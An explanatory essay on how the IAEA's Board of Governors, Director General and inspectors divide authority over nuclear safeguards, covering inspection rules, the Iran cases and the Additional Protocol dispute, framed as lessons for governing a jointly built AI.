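# Who Directs and Who Inspects at the IAEA: the Board of Governors, the Director General, and Lessons for a Jointly Built AI

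## What are the IAEA's Board of Governors, Director General and safeguards?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich treats this dual role as a paradox in *Inspectors for Peace*, since spreading nuclear know-how can also help a country towards a bomb. The Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare the results with what the state has declared. If the two do not match, other governments, the 35 on the IAEA's Board of Governors, decide whether to accuse the state of breaking its word.

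Inspectors need freedom from politics, because nobody would trust a measurement that depended on a government's wishes. But accusing a state is a political act that can lead to sanctions or worse, and few states would leave it to a civil servant. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. Laboratory work found the traces, but governments voted on what to do about them. According to CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 23 states voted for the resolution, China, Russia and Niger voted against it, eight abstained, and one did not vote because it was behind on its dues.

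People planning a jointly built AI, a frontier system that several states would develop and own through a common body, look at this arrangement because they face a similar division of roles. Governments would want to decide what the system is for and what it may not do, while a technical staff would have to train and run it without taking orders from individual governments.

### Safeguards

Uranium and plutonium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and analysis by which the IAEA checks that the material stays in peaceful use. Each state reports how much material it holds and where, and inspectors check these reports against the material itself. Safeguards do not physically stop a state from diverting material, but the hope is that a government that expects to be caught will not try. The guidelines for modern safeguards set the aim as detecting and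 deterring diversion, which is a more modest aim than preventing the spread of weapons, as Roehrlich explained at a talk summarised in *Inspectors for Peace* (2023) by the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

American planners in the 1940s thought this hope was too weak to rely on. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN's first atomic energy commission, told the commission that safeguards alone could not guarantee protection against a nation bent on aggression. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union countered with national ownership and periodic international inspection, which the Western members dismissed as inadequate, and the talks ended without agreement. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018) shows how the idea the West had rejected became central to nuclear diplomacy over the following two decades.

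In the IAEA's first years, safeguards covered particular items, such as a reactor or a batch of fuel that the Agency or another state had supplied. A country could have one reactor under inspection and another that inspectors never saw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities to prove it. The five have no such duty, although they have offered some civilian activities for inspection. Smaller states have long complained that this arrangement entrenches the dominance of the great powers.

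This duty takes effect through a contract called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and follows a model text, INFCIRC/153. The NPT alone is not enough because, as Roehrlich points out, the Agency can carry out safeguards in a country only after it has negotiated and signed an agreement with that country. Inspectors therefore rely on the rights that a state has granted in writing, and a charge of cheating is a charge that the state has broken its agreement with the Agency.

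The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, allows all this because of a clause that few people took seriously at the time. During the final negotiations in 1956, Thailand proposed, evidently at American prompting, that the Agency could apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if the state asked. David Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), recalls that the more cynical delegations thought the idea naive, because no sensible government would ask to be inspected. A drafting committee, working late at night, did not bother to write a rule for recovering the cost of these safeguards. The clause later became a legal basis for safeguards under the NPT.

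### The three organs

Articles V, VI and VII of the IAEA's Statute set up a General Conference, a Board of Governors and a staff under a Director General.

The General Conference is a yearly meeting of all the member states, now about 180, with one vote each. It elects most of the Board, admits new members, and approves the budget and the Board's choice of Director General. It has little power over the Board. It may discuss anything within the scope of the Statute and make recommendations. It can approve the budget or send it back with comments, but cannot rewrite it, and according to Fischer it never sent one back in the Agency's first forty years.

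The Board holds most of the power, with "authority to carry out the functions of the Agency". It approves safeguards agreements, draws up the budget, and judges whether states have kept to their agreements. If a state has not, the Board reports this to the Security Council.

Designation is one of two routes onto the Board. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced member from each of the eight listed regions not represented among the ten. In practice this produces thirteen designated seats. A designation lasts one year, but the Board can renew it without limit, so the leading nuclear states rarely leave. Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". In June 2026 the European Union (2026) took note that the Board had made its designations for the coming year under the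 Statute, but called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, was violating the sovereignty of another IAEA member state.

The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, about half of them each September. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, Eastern Europe has three, the Middle East and South Asia has two, South East Asia and the Pacific has one, and the Far East has one. A state that has held one of these 20 seats cannot be re-elected to one for the next term. The other two seats move among the African, Asian and Pacific regions, and the Statute does not bar consecutive terms in them. The eleven members elected in September 2025 included Niger (IAEA, 2025), which a year later cast one of the three votes against reporting Iran.

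The states of each region usually settle among themselves whose turn it is to serve on the Board, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) archival history of the Board's seats. A state that no regional group will admit therefore has no way to get a seat. Kazakhstan was in that position for three decades. Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and the Far East group then let it in. Twelve states still belong to no group.

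The Board has 35 seats, of which 13 are designated and 22 elected, according to the Arms Control Association. These numbers are consistent with the seat rules in the Statute text on the Agency's website. Some accounts instead give 43 seats, the total under an amendment that the General Conference approved in 1999 but that is still not in force. It would raise the designated seats to 18 and the elected ones to 25. Two-thirds of all member states must first accept it, and the number required rises as new members join, according to a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office. Mayhew counts 68 acceptances by 2025 against the 120 required, with fewer than two new ones in an average year. The Board and the General Conference would also each have to approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list assigning every member state to a region, and nobody has produced a list that could pass.

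Each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions, but the size of the budget requires a two-thirds majority. The Board may require two-thirds on other matters too, and has done so for choosing a Director General. It also sets its own calendar and usually meets five times a year, according to *The IAEA* (Rauf, 2019). Tariq Rauf, a former senior official in the Agency's verification policy office, wrote the paper while the Board was looking for a new Director General.

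For the rest of the year, the Agency is run by its staff, the Secretariat, which had about 2,500 people when Rauf wrote. The Director General leads the staff as "chief administrative officer", oversees the inspectors and reports their results. The Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, and the Statute sets no limit on the number of terms.

### The two halves of Article VII

Article VII makes the Director General answerable to governments but also bars governments from interfering in the Director General's work. Paragraph B places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. Under paragraph F, neither the Director General nor the staff may ask for or accept orders from "any source external to the Agency", and every member state undertakes not to try to influence them in their duties.

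On a first reading, the two paragraphs seem consistent, because the Board is part of the Agency and its instructions do not come from outside. An ambassador who telephones an inspector to ask for a more lenient report breaks paragraph F, but the same ambassador acts under paragraph B when voting in the boardroom to request a report on a country.

The Board consists of the same governments that promise in paragraph F to leave the staff alone. Suppose a majority of the Board wanted the Director General to declare a state's explanation of some uranium traces satisfactory, when the inspectors did not believe it. Paragraph B makes no exception to the Board's control for inspection findings. Paragraph F does not obviously help, because it covers instructions from external sources and the Board is not external. Yet if the Director General obeyed, the finding would reflect the Board's vote instead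 of the inspectors' judgment, and the members' promise would mean very little.

Rauf interprets the article to mean that the Director General takes direction from the Board on policy, money and management, but not on safeguards conclusions, where the Director General in effect judges states, some of which sit on the Board. This is a sensible way to make the article work, and a Board that wants credible findings has good reason to respect it. However, the division does not appear in the words of the Statute, and Rauf offers it as a personal view. Rauf also stressed to Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that member states fund the Agency and give the Director General instructions under paragraphs A and B. Those paragraphs name the Board, not states acting alone.

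Dividing the subject matter also assumes that people can tell technical questions from political ones. How much uranium a sample contains is clearly a technical question. Whether a government has cooperated enough and which unanswered question to press are harder to classify. Roehrlich finds the Agency's separation of the two "largely artificial" throughout its history, and traces the problem to before the Agency existed. In August 1955, scientists from six countries met in Geneva to work out how to stop states diverting nuclear fuel. The American delegate, the physicist Isidor Rabi, promised to discuss "a technical problem in a technical manner". The participants largely did so, but their discussions made it clear that any system of control would have strong political implications.

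### The founding bargain

President Eisenhower proposed the Agency in December 1953 as a bank of nuclear material, to which the nuclear powers would contribute and from which other countries would draw for peaceful projects. He recommended it to the UN as something that could begin without the quarrels that worldwide inspection would cause. Safeguards were added as American officials grew worried about where the material might end up, so protecting inspectors was not the main purpose of the Board's design.

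Eight states, led by the United States, drafted the IAEA's Statute. Twelve states, now including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, revised it in Washington between February and April 1956. Fischer, who took part in the negotiations and later worked at the Agency for more than two decades, describes the result as a "remarkable concentration of executive power" in the Board. In most UN agencies, a conference of all members had the final say and the chief executive could submit a budget directly to it, whereas the IAEA's Director General had to go through the Board.

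Western governments wanted this because they hoped to keep the Agency away from the UN General Assembly, where colonialism and South Africa's racial policies dominated debate, and to prevent developing countries from using their numbers in the General Conference to expand technical aid. The Soviet Union preferred an agency answerable to the Security Council, where it held a veto, and it secured a requirement that the Agency report to the Council whenever questions of international security arose. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* adds that Moscow saw the Agency as a way to gain political influence and scientific contacts, and to keep the United States from dominating civilian nuclear energy abroad.

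Developing countries wanted a stronger General Conference and more elected seats on the Board. India's delegate warned that a Board run by a few industrial states would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India nonetheless supplied the formula for allocating seats that the Board still uses. By Fischer's account, nine of the twelve drafting states could expect a more or less permanent place under it, and the other three would serve every second year. The first Board had 23 members, which rose to 25 in 1963 and has been 35 since China joined.

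The strong Board was thus a settlement about who would hold power over a technology that many governments expected to need. States fought for seats because the Board's decisions could affect their own nuclear programmes. In the talk summarised by the VCDNP, Roehrlich saw the main conflict of those years as between rich and poor countries more than between East and West. Many newly independent states found inspection reminiscent of the colonial rule they had just escaped.

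### The Vienna spirit

The Board can decide by simple majority, but IAEA diplomats developed a habit of negotiating until nobody objected, which they called the "Vienna spirit". A state under suspicion could not easily dismiss a decision as the work of its rivals if its friends had accepted it too.

Consensus had not always been the custom. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" of Western powers and their allies on the Board, and wanted the seats divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Consensus could also make agreement harder. In 1996 and 1997 the chair of the talks on enlarging the Board assumed that any solution needed everyone's agreement, although the Statute requires only a two-thirds vote of the General Conference on an amendment. The resulting package collapsed when the African states and Morocco put forward their own texts.

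*Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay, 2012) reported a "dissipation" of the Vienna spirit of consensus and blamed sharper divisions between developed and developing countries. *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs, 2020) pointed instead to a quarrel between the United States and Russia. Recent votes on Iran fit Hibbs's explanation better. When the Board censured Iran in June 2024, 20 members voted in favour, 12 abstained, and only Russia and China voted against (USIP, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, 2024). Three months later, *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (Rauf, 2024) described "rampant politicization" and factions, and listed Syria, North Korea and naval nuclear propulsion among the other subjects that divided the Board. The Board can still act, because the Statute never required consensus. But a state facing an accusation can now usually point to governments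 on the Board that refused to support it, and in Iran's case two of those governments hold vetoes in the Security Council.

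## Who decides what inspectors do from day to day?

Inspections continue when the Board is divided, because hardly any of them need a vote. The Board settles the general terms in advance, and the Director General and the Secretariat work within them. Standing authority is the power the Director General can use without going back to the Board. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Board usually meets five times a year, so it could not approve each check individually.

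The authority for day-to-day inspections comes from a few general approvals by the Board. The Board approves every safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, as it did for Equatorial Guinea and Somalia in the year to June 2025. It also approves the staff who may serve as inspectors. Its budget comes with a programme of work. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) is the current one and covers two years.

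Once a comprehensive safeguards agreement is in force, the Agency has both the right and the obligation to inspect. Its staff therefore don't need to suspect a state of anything to justify a visit, and a state that receives one has no reason to feel accused.

### From the agreement to a plan

The model text for these agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is much the same for a country with one research reactor as for a country with fifty power stations. The Secretariat and the state fill in the detail through Subsidiary Arrangements, which they should complete within 90 days. They can revise them later without amending the agreement. The Agency uses the state's design information about each facility to mark out material balance areas (zones in which it can measure everything that enters and leaves) and to pick the strategic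 points that inspectors will visit. A state cannot delay inspections by prolonging the talks, because the Agency may start work on the declared material as soon as the agreement takes effect.

The Secretariat then decides how much inspecting the state needs. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a group of specialists looks at the technically plausible ways the state could obtain enough material for a bomb. They estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material get the most frequent and intensive checks. Several levels of managers and a committee review the resulting plan before the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it. A yearly schedule of visits follows, and staff can change it as new information arrives.

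According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the analysis excludes any judgement about whether a government wants a bomb. Two states with identical plants should therefore start from the same list of routes. But the staff also weigh six state-specific factors, including how good the state's own accounting is and how well it has cooperated. The glossary describes these factors as objective, but the civil servants who assess them need more judgement to grade a government's cooperation than to count its reactors. When the Secretariat revised this planning method, it explained the change to 25 Board members in informal consultations. There is a separate dispute over who may change methods and how.

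### Choosing the inspectors

A state can refuse an inspector whom the Board has approved. The Director General sends the state the person's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. The model agreement does not require it to give a reason for refusing. The state may also ask the Director General to withdraw an inspector it accepted earlier. In either case the Agency has to propose somebody else. The Additional Protocol makes acceptance a little easier for the Agency to obtain, since an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

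If a state rejects inspectors so often that it hampers inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. Without going that far, a state can allow every inspection but exclude the inspectors who know its plants best. Iran did something close to this in September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors.

### Ad hoc inspections, routine inspections and complementary access

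Ad hoc inspections take place mostly when a state's agreement with the Agency is new. The state sends the Agency an initial report on all its nuclear material, and inspectors check it on site, with at least a week's notice. Until the two sides have agreed on strategic points, inspectors may visit any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. They will have less access later, so the state has a reason to finish negotiating. The Agency can also make ad hoc inspections of material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived, with 24 hours' notice.

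Routine inspections follow for as long as the agreement lasts. The Secretariat chooses the dates. It gives 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most other places, but it may make some visits unannounced, at random. On a routine visit, inspectors may examine the accounts and go to the agreed strategic points, but they have no right to go elsewhere in the facility.

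The model agreement also limits how much inspection the Agency can do each year. Each reactor or sealed store adds one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 working days, to a total for the country. The Agency can use more of that total on one reactor than another, though a state that thinks it is being singled out can demand a consultation. For plants handling plutonium, the yearly maximum in person-days is 30 × √E, but never less than 450, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with 900 kg could therefore receive up to 900 person-days of inspection a year, and a plant with four times as much could receive only twice as many. Changing these maximums requires the state's agreement and a Board decision that the change is reasonable.

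A state may send its own officials along with the inspectors, as long as they do not cause delay. Inspectors may not operate any equipment or give orders to plant staff. A state can also declare that unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access. It must then work out with the Agency how the inspectors can still do their job. The Director General has to report the arrangement to the Board, which is certain to hear about few other events in routine inspection work.

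Complementary access is the most intrusive of the three, and it exists only where a state has an Additional Protocol in force. The Secretariat can ask to see places where the state has declared no nuclear material, such as another building on a reactor site or a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. It does so to check that nothing undeclared is there, or to clear up an inconsistency in what the state has told it, which it must normally let the state explain first. Notice is 24 hours, or as little as two when inspectors are already on the site. The state can insist on "managed access", such as covering equipment to protect commercial secrets, so long as the inspectors can still answer their question. At some locations away from nuclear sites, a state that cannot let inspectors in may try to satisfy the Agency by other means.

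Inspectors use this power sparingly. Of 3,011 field verifications in 2018, 183 were complementary accesses, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. In June 2025 the Agency could not use it at all in 47 states with safeguards agreements, because they had no Additional Protocol in force. If these ordinary powers are not enough, the Agency can take the much bigger step of seeking a special inspection.

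### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

To decide how often inspectors should visit a store of plutonium, the Agency starts from two figures, an amount of material and a length of time. This avoids most of the argument that governments could otherwise have over each store.

The significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which the Agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in nearly two tonnes of uranium at a typical reactor enrichment of 4 per cent. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture and are not the minimum that a bomb physically needs. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns that people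 often get this wrong. The Agency also uses the significant quantity as a unit of account, and had about 236,000 of them under safeguards at the end of 2023.

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a weapon. In its glossary, it estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The traditional goals are to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for these materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Agency may accept longer times in a state where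 it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. The newer plans for individual states set their own targets, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

With these figures in place, a government that dislikes monthly visits to its plutonium store has to argue about plutonium stores in general, and so does a rival that wants that government treated more harshly. Both can still lobby to change the figures, but the staff can answer complaints about a particular visit by pointing to a rule that was set before the dispute began.

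The same practice gives the Board a standard to cite, not just a suspicion. After the military attacks of June 2025, Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its damaged sites and its stock of enriched uranium. In a March 2026 statement published by the IAEA (2026), the Director General told the Board that inspectors had not seen the stock for more than eight months and that checking it was "long overdue" by standard safeguards practice. The Board repeated the point in a resolution that year. In a letter of 2 February quoted by the IAEA (2026), Iran argued that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. A timeliness goal can't settle that dispute, but because there was one, governments argued about whether Iran had an excuse, when they might otherwise have argued about whether eight months was a long time.

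### A mismatch at a reactor

Suppose a power reactor's records list 412 spent fuel assemblies in the storage pond, but an inspector on a routine visit counts 411. A spent assembly from a large reactor may contain around 5 kg of plutonium, so it would take two to exceed a significant quantity.

The Agency's basic calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − stock actually found

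At a reactor, the gap between recorded and measured material should be zero because fuel comes in pieces that people can count, but it rarely is at a plant that processes powders and liquids. If such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error alone is 8 kg, which equals a significant quantity. Staff there have to judge statistically whether a gap is larger than measurement error can explain, whereas at a reactor's fuel pond they only need to find out where a missing assembly is.

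The inspector counts again, checks serial numbers and compares the accounts with the reactor's operating log. If something needs moving, the inspector has to ask the operator to move it. Perhaps a clerk entered one assembly twice, or recorded a shipment a day late. The inspector first decides whether that explanation is good enough. If it is, the operator corrects the books and the matter may end there.

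If the explanation is weak, the case goes to the specialists in Vienna who follow that country. They can review camera footage, seals and the state's earlier reports, and order satellite images. They decide whether the missing assembly looks like bad bookkeeping or part of a pattern. They can also bring the next visit forward or make it unannounced, within the yearly cap.

The state must clarify its reports when the Secretariat asks. It must also send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more material than a limit set in its Subsidiary Arrangements. The Director General can also press for a special report, as he did with Iran over its enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). The model agreement sets no deadline for clarifications, so officials have to decide how long to wait. An honest operator may need weeks to search an old pond, but a dishonest one could use that time to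 extract the plutonium, which might take as little as a month by the glossary's estimate.

If the answers remain unsatisfactory, the Director General must decide whether to tell the Board. The Statute requires him to pass on any non-compliance that inspectors report, but it does not set the number of fuel assemblies or weeks at which an open question becomes non-compliance. He can keep treating the case as a technical matter, mention it in a regular statement to the Board, or send a separate report.

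Under the model agreement, two of the Board's powers depend on what the Director General reports to it. The Board can demand urgent action from a state "upon report of the Director General". It can also go to the Security Council without proof that anyone stole anything, if it finds, based on information he has reported, that the Agency is unable to verify that there was no diversion. A government can still voice its suspicions in the boardroom whenever it likes, and the Board can instruct the Director General to report on a country.

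### The yearly report and its grades

Most states are never the subject of a separate report. The Board learns about them from the Director General's annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which sets out the Secretariat's conclusions. The Board takes note of the report and authorises publication of a summary, the Safeguards Statement, but does not vote on the conclusion for each state.

The best grade is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the Secretariat must find no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities in the country. Only a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol can qualify. For 2025 the Secretariat gave this grade to 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements, according to the European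 Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Once a state receives the grade, the Agency can reduce some of its checks there. Rasheed (2026) reported in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates received the grade for the fourth year running.

In 2023 the Agency reached a narrower conclusion for 107 states, that declared material remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion does not cover material that a state may have hidden. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items, so the conclusion for them covers only those items. For the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, it covers selected civilian facilities.

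The Secretariat no longer draws conclusions for states that still have an old form of agreement that suspends most inspection rights. The Board replaced the standard text in 2005, but thirteen states with little or no nuclear material had not updated theirs by June 2025. The Secretariat also could not reach a conclusion for 2025 on material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

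A state can get a lower grade without being at fault. Ukraine missed the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material, and the European Union pointed out that the Agency had found no indication of a proliferation concern there. If governments had voted on the grade, it might easily have been more generous or harsher, depending on who sat on the Board that year.

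The IAEA has few safeguards staff for the size of the job. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts 192 states under safeguards. According to an undated IAEA brochure, a core group of more than 275 inspectors spends over 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 50 days each. In 2025 the Agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and verified over 24,000 seals. The latest full figures for staff and money are for 2023, when the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the regular budget pays for inspections, while new equipment and methods increasingly depend on voluntary contributions from member states.

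Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, observed in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the number of field checks in 2025 was about the same as in 2018, although the amount of material under safeguards has kept growing. The Secretariat's decisions about where to send its inspectors therefore matter more each year.

### Who takes which decision

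| Decision | Who takes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a safeguards agreement or Additional Protocol | Board | The state must also consent |
| Set the programme and budget | Board, with the General Conference's approval | Two-thirds majority on the amount |
| Approve staff as inspectors | Board | Each state may refuse individuals |
| Settle Subsidiary Arrangements | Secretariat and the state | Terms of the safeguards agreement |
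| Approve the inspection plan for a state | Deputy Director General for Safeguards | Rights in the agreement, and the budget |
| Choose when and where to make routine inspections | Secretariat | Strategic points, notice periods and yearly caps |
| Request complementary access | Secretariat | Additional Protocol in force; managed access |
| Accept or reject an explanation for a mismatch | Inspector, then specialists in Vienna | Evidence from records, cameras, seals and samples |
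| Restrict access in unusual circumstances | The state, which must then agree arrangements with the Agency | Director General reports the arrangement to the Board |
| Tell the Board about an unresolved case | Director General | Duty to pass on non-compliance that inspectors report |
| Draw the yearly conclusion for a state | Secretariat | Type of agreement, and access during the year |
| Publish the Safeguards Statement | Board | Confidentiality of state information |
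| Demand urgent action from a state | Board | Needs a report from the Director General |

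## Who decides when the rules or methods of inspection change?

The Director General can change an inspection schedule without asking the Board, but it is less clear who may change the Agency's general inspection methods. The staff who propose such a change may consider it technical, while a government subject to inspection may see it as a new obligation. The Statute contains no test for distinguishing the two, so governments have argued over each case. The longest of these arguments began in 1991, when inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme that years of regular inspections had missed.

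### Programme 93+2

Before the war, inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared, at the places where Iraq declared it. They did what the system required, but the system gave them little chance of finding anything Iraq had left out. People in the field call a state's declaration correct if the listed material is there, and complete if the state has left nothing off the list. The Secretariat was good at checking correctness and wanted the means to check completeness too.

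In June 1993 the Board asked the Director General, Hans Blix, for concrete proposals. That December the Secretariat presented Programme 93+2, a plan to work out within two years what new measures would cost, whether they would work and whether they were legal. Twenty member states helped, some by hosting trials. Finland let inspectors test wider access and visits without notice, and found that its laws would need further work before it could accept them routinely.

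Blix brought the results to the Board in March 1995. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) reproduces his report and much of the debate. He asked the governors to confirm some principles, but not yet to approve particular measures. The first principle was that comprehensive safeguards agreements exist to verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete.

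Brazil's governor, Machado Quintella, replied that this was a new idea presented as an old one. She had read the records of the committee that wrote the model agreement in 1970 and found nothing to support the Secretariat's account of the drafters' intent. She argued that techniques could develop, but that a safeguards agreement was a legal instrument "not subject to evolution", and a state had to sign something new before more could be required of it. Cuba wanted every member state to take part on equal terms in any discussion of extending the Agency's powers. Ireland answered that it was unreasonable to limit what the Agency could do and still expect it to provide the assurances the world required.

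Mexico took a position between these. It accepted that all the proposed measures served the purpose of the existing agreements, but held that some went beyond the powers in those agreements. Mexico said that even if the Board accepted the absence of hidden activities as a goal of safeguards, that would not give inspectors the right to do whatever the goal required.

The Board endorsed the general direction of the programme and asked for detailed proposals. In June 1995 the Secretariat presented its measures in two parts. Part 1 contained measures it believed it could carry out under existing agreements, such as collecting design information earlier, using satellite images and taking environmental samples (wiping surfaces to pick up traces of uranium or plutonium). Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, such as getting information about, and access to, every stage of a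 country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste.

Changes to inspection fell into two groups, depending on whether they required a state to give something it had not already promised. Wiping a surface in an enrichment plant, for example, is a new technique, but inspectors already have the right to visit the plant. The ordinary agreement does not give them the right to visit a workshop that holds no nuclear material.

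The Secretariat did this sorting itself. The Board then took note of Blix's plan to carry out Part 1, meaning that it acknowledged the plan without formally approving it. It also urged states to cooperate, on the understanding that the Secretariat would consult them individually about their concerns. Fischer later wrote in his history that the Board had "authorized" these measures, which is stronger than the wording in the record. This difference in wording had little practical effect. By the end of June 1997, inspectors had taken samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells, the shielded rooms in which staff handle highly radioactive material, in 26 states.

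### The making of the Additional Protocol

Governments took much more control over Part 2. The Secretariat wrote a first draft of a protocol in December 1995, a second in February 1996 and a formal text for the Board's June meeting. The Board then handed the draft to a committee that any member state could join, as could other states that had comprehensive safeguards agreements or were obliged to sign them. Representatives of 61 states went through it article by article. The January 1997 session alone took 26 meetings, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). The committee agreed on a text in April, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

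The Secretariat obtained wider access and more information, but governments insisted on strict protection for confidential information. The Board generally endorsed the Secretariat's rules for this but asked for improvements. The Board also kept the power to amend two technical lists in the Protocol, one of activities and one of equipment and materials that states must report. Experts from any interested member state advise it on changes. Each new item gives dozens of governments another thing to report, so the decision isn't left to engineers, even though they could probably draw up a better list of centrifuge components than diplomats could.

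If a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement signs a Protocol, it must accept all the measures in the model, but the five nuclear-weapon states may choose which to accept. Blix's staff mostly prevailed on what inspectors needed. But the Board cannot make any state sign, so states that disliked the result could stay out, and dozens still do.

### Must inspectors check that a declaration is complete?

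The Protocol did not settle the disagreement between Blix and Brazil. The question hardly matters for a state that has signed an Additional Protocol, but where a state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the answer determines whether inspectors exceed their authority when they look for hidden material.

Laura Rockwood (2014), in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, defended the Secretariat's reading, which she had helped to shape as the longtime head of safeguards in the Agency's legal office. She relied on paragraph 2 of the model agreement, which gives the Agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. On this reading, "all" includes material that the state should have declared but did not, since otherwise a government could keep a plant out of routine inspection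 by not declaring it. She also cited a series of Board decisions from the early 1990s onwards. Blix's 1995 report had similarly argued that the law had always allowed the Agency to check whether declarations were complete, and that it rarely did so before Iraq because it lacked the practical means.

The international lawyer Dan Joyner answered her in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood*. Paragraph 2 also requires the Agency to apply safeguards "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and nearly all of those terms concern declared material. The exception is the special inspection, which has its own procedure. Joyner thought it absurd that the drafters would have given the Agency a large task and the tools for only half of it. He argued that Rockwood's reading would let inspectors demand access anywhere in a country, as often as they liked, until they were satisfied. On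 that reading, a state that signed an Additional Protocol would be reducing the Agency's powers, because the Protocol limits where inspectors can go and how.

Joyner also denied that the Board's decisions could settle the matter. Each safeguards agreement is a treaty between the Agency and a particular state, and the Board speaks for only one party. He cited the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, in which the Court found that resolutions adopted without Japan's support were not an agreed interpretation of the whaling treaty.

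The dispute had practical consequences for Iran, which had signed an Additional Protocol but stopped applying it. In a February 2013 report, the Secretariat wrote that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. In a footnote, it added that the Board had confirmed "on numerous occasions" since 1992 that the Agency must seek to verify completeness. In *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran*, published by Arms Control Law, Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont checked one of the Board records cited in the footnote, from the March 1995 debate. He found that Mexico, India, Pakistan, China, Algeria, Turkey and Russia, among others, had shared some of Brazil's and Cuba's reservations. The Board endorsed the chair's closing summary, which mentioned completeness, but Dupont read this as support for the programme's general direction and saw no sign that the objectors had changed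 their minds.

Joyner and Dupont are persuasive about the Board. A body that avoids a vote because its members disagree cannot easily claim later that they agreed. But Joyner's argument about unlimited access is weaker, because a duty to look for something does not include a right to enter every building. Mexico drew this distinction in 1995, and the Secretariat accepted it in practice when it asked for new authority for the Part 2 measures. Staff in Vienna can study satellite images, compare trade records and question a government without entering any building. Joyner called the distinction between authority and tools "illusory", but his own account includes special inspections, which would make little sense if the Agency had no role concerning undeclared material.

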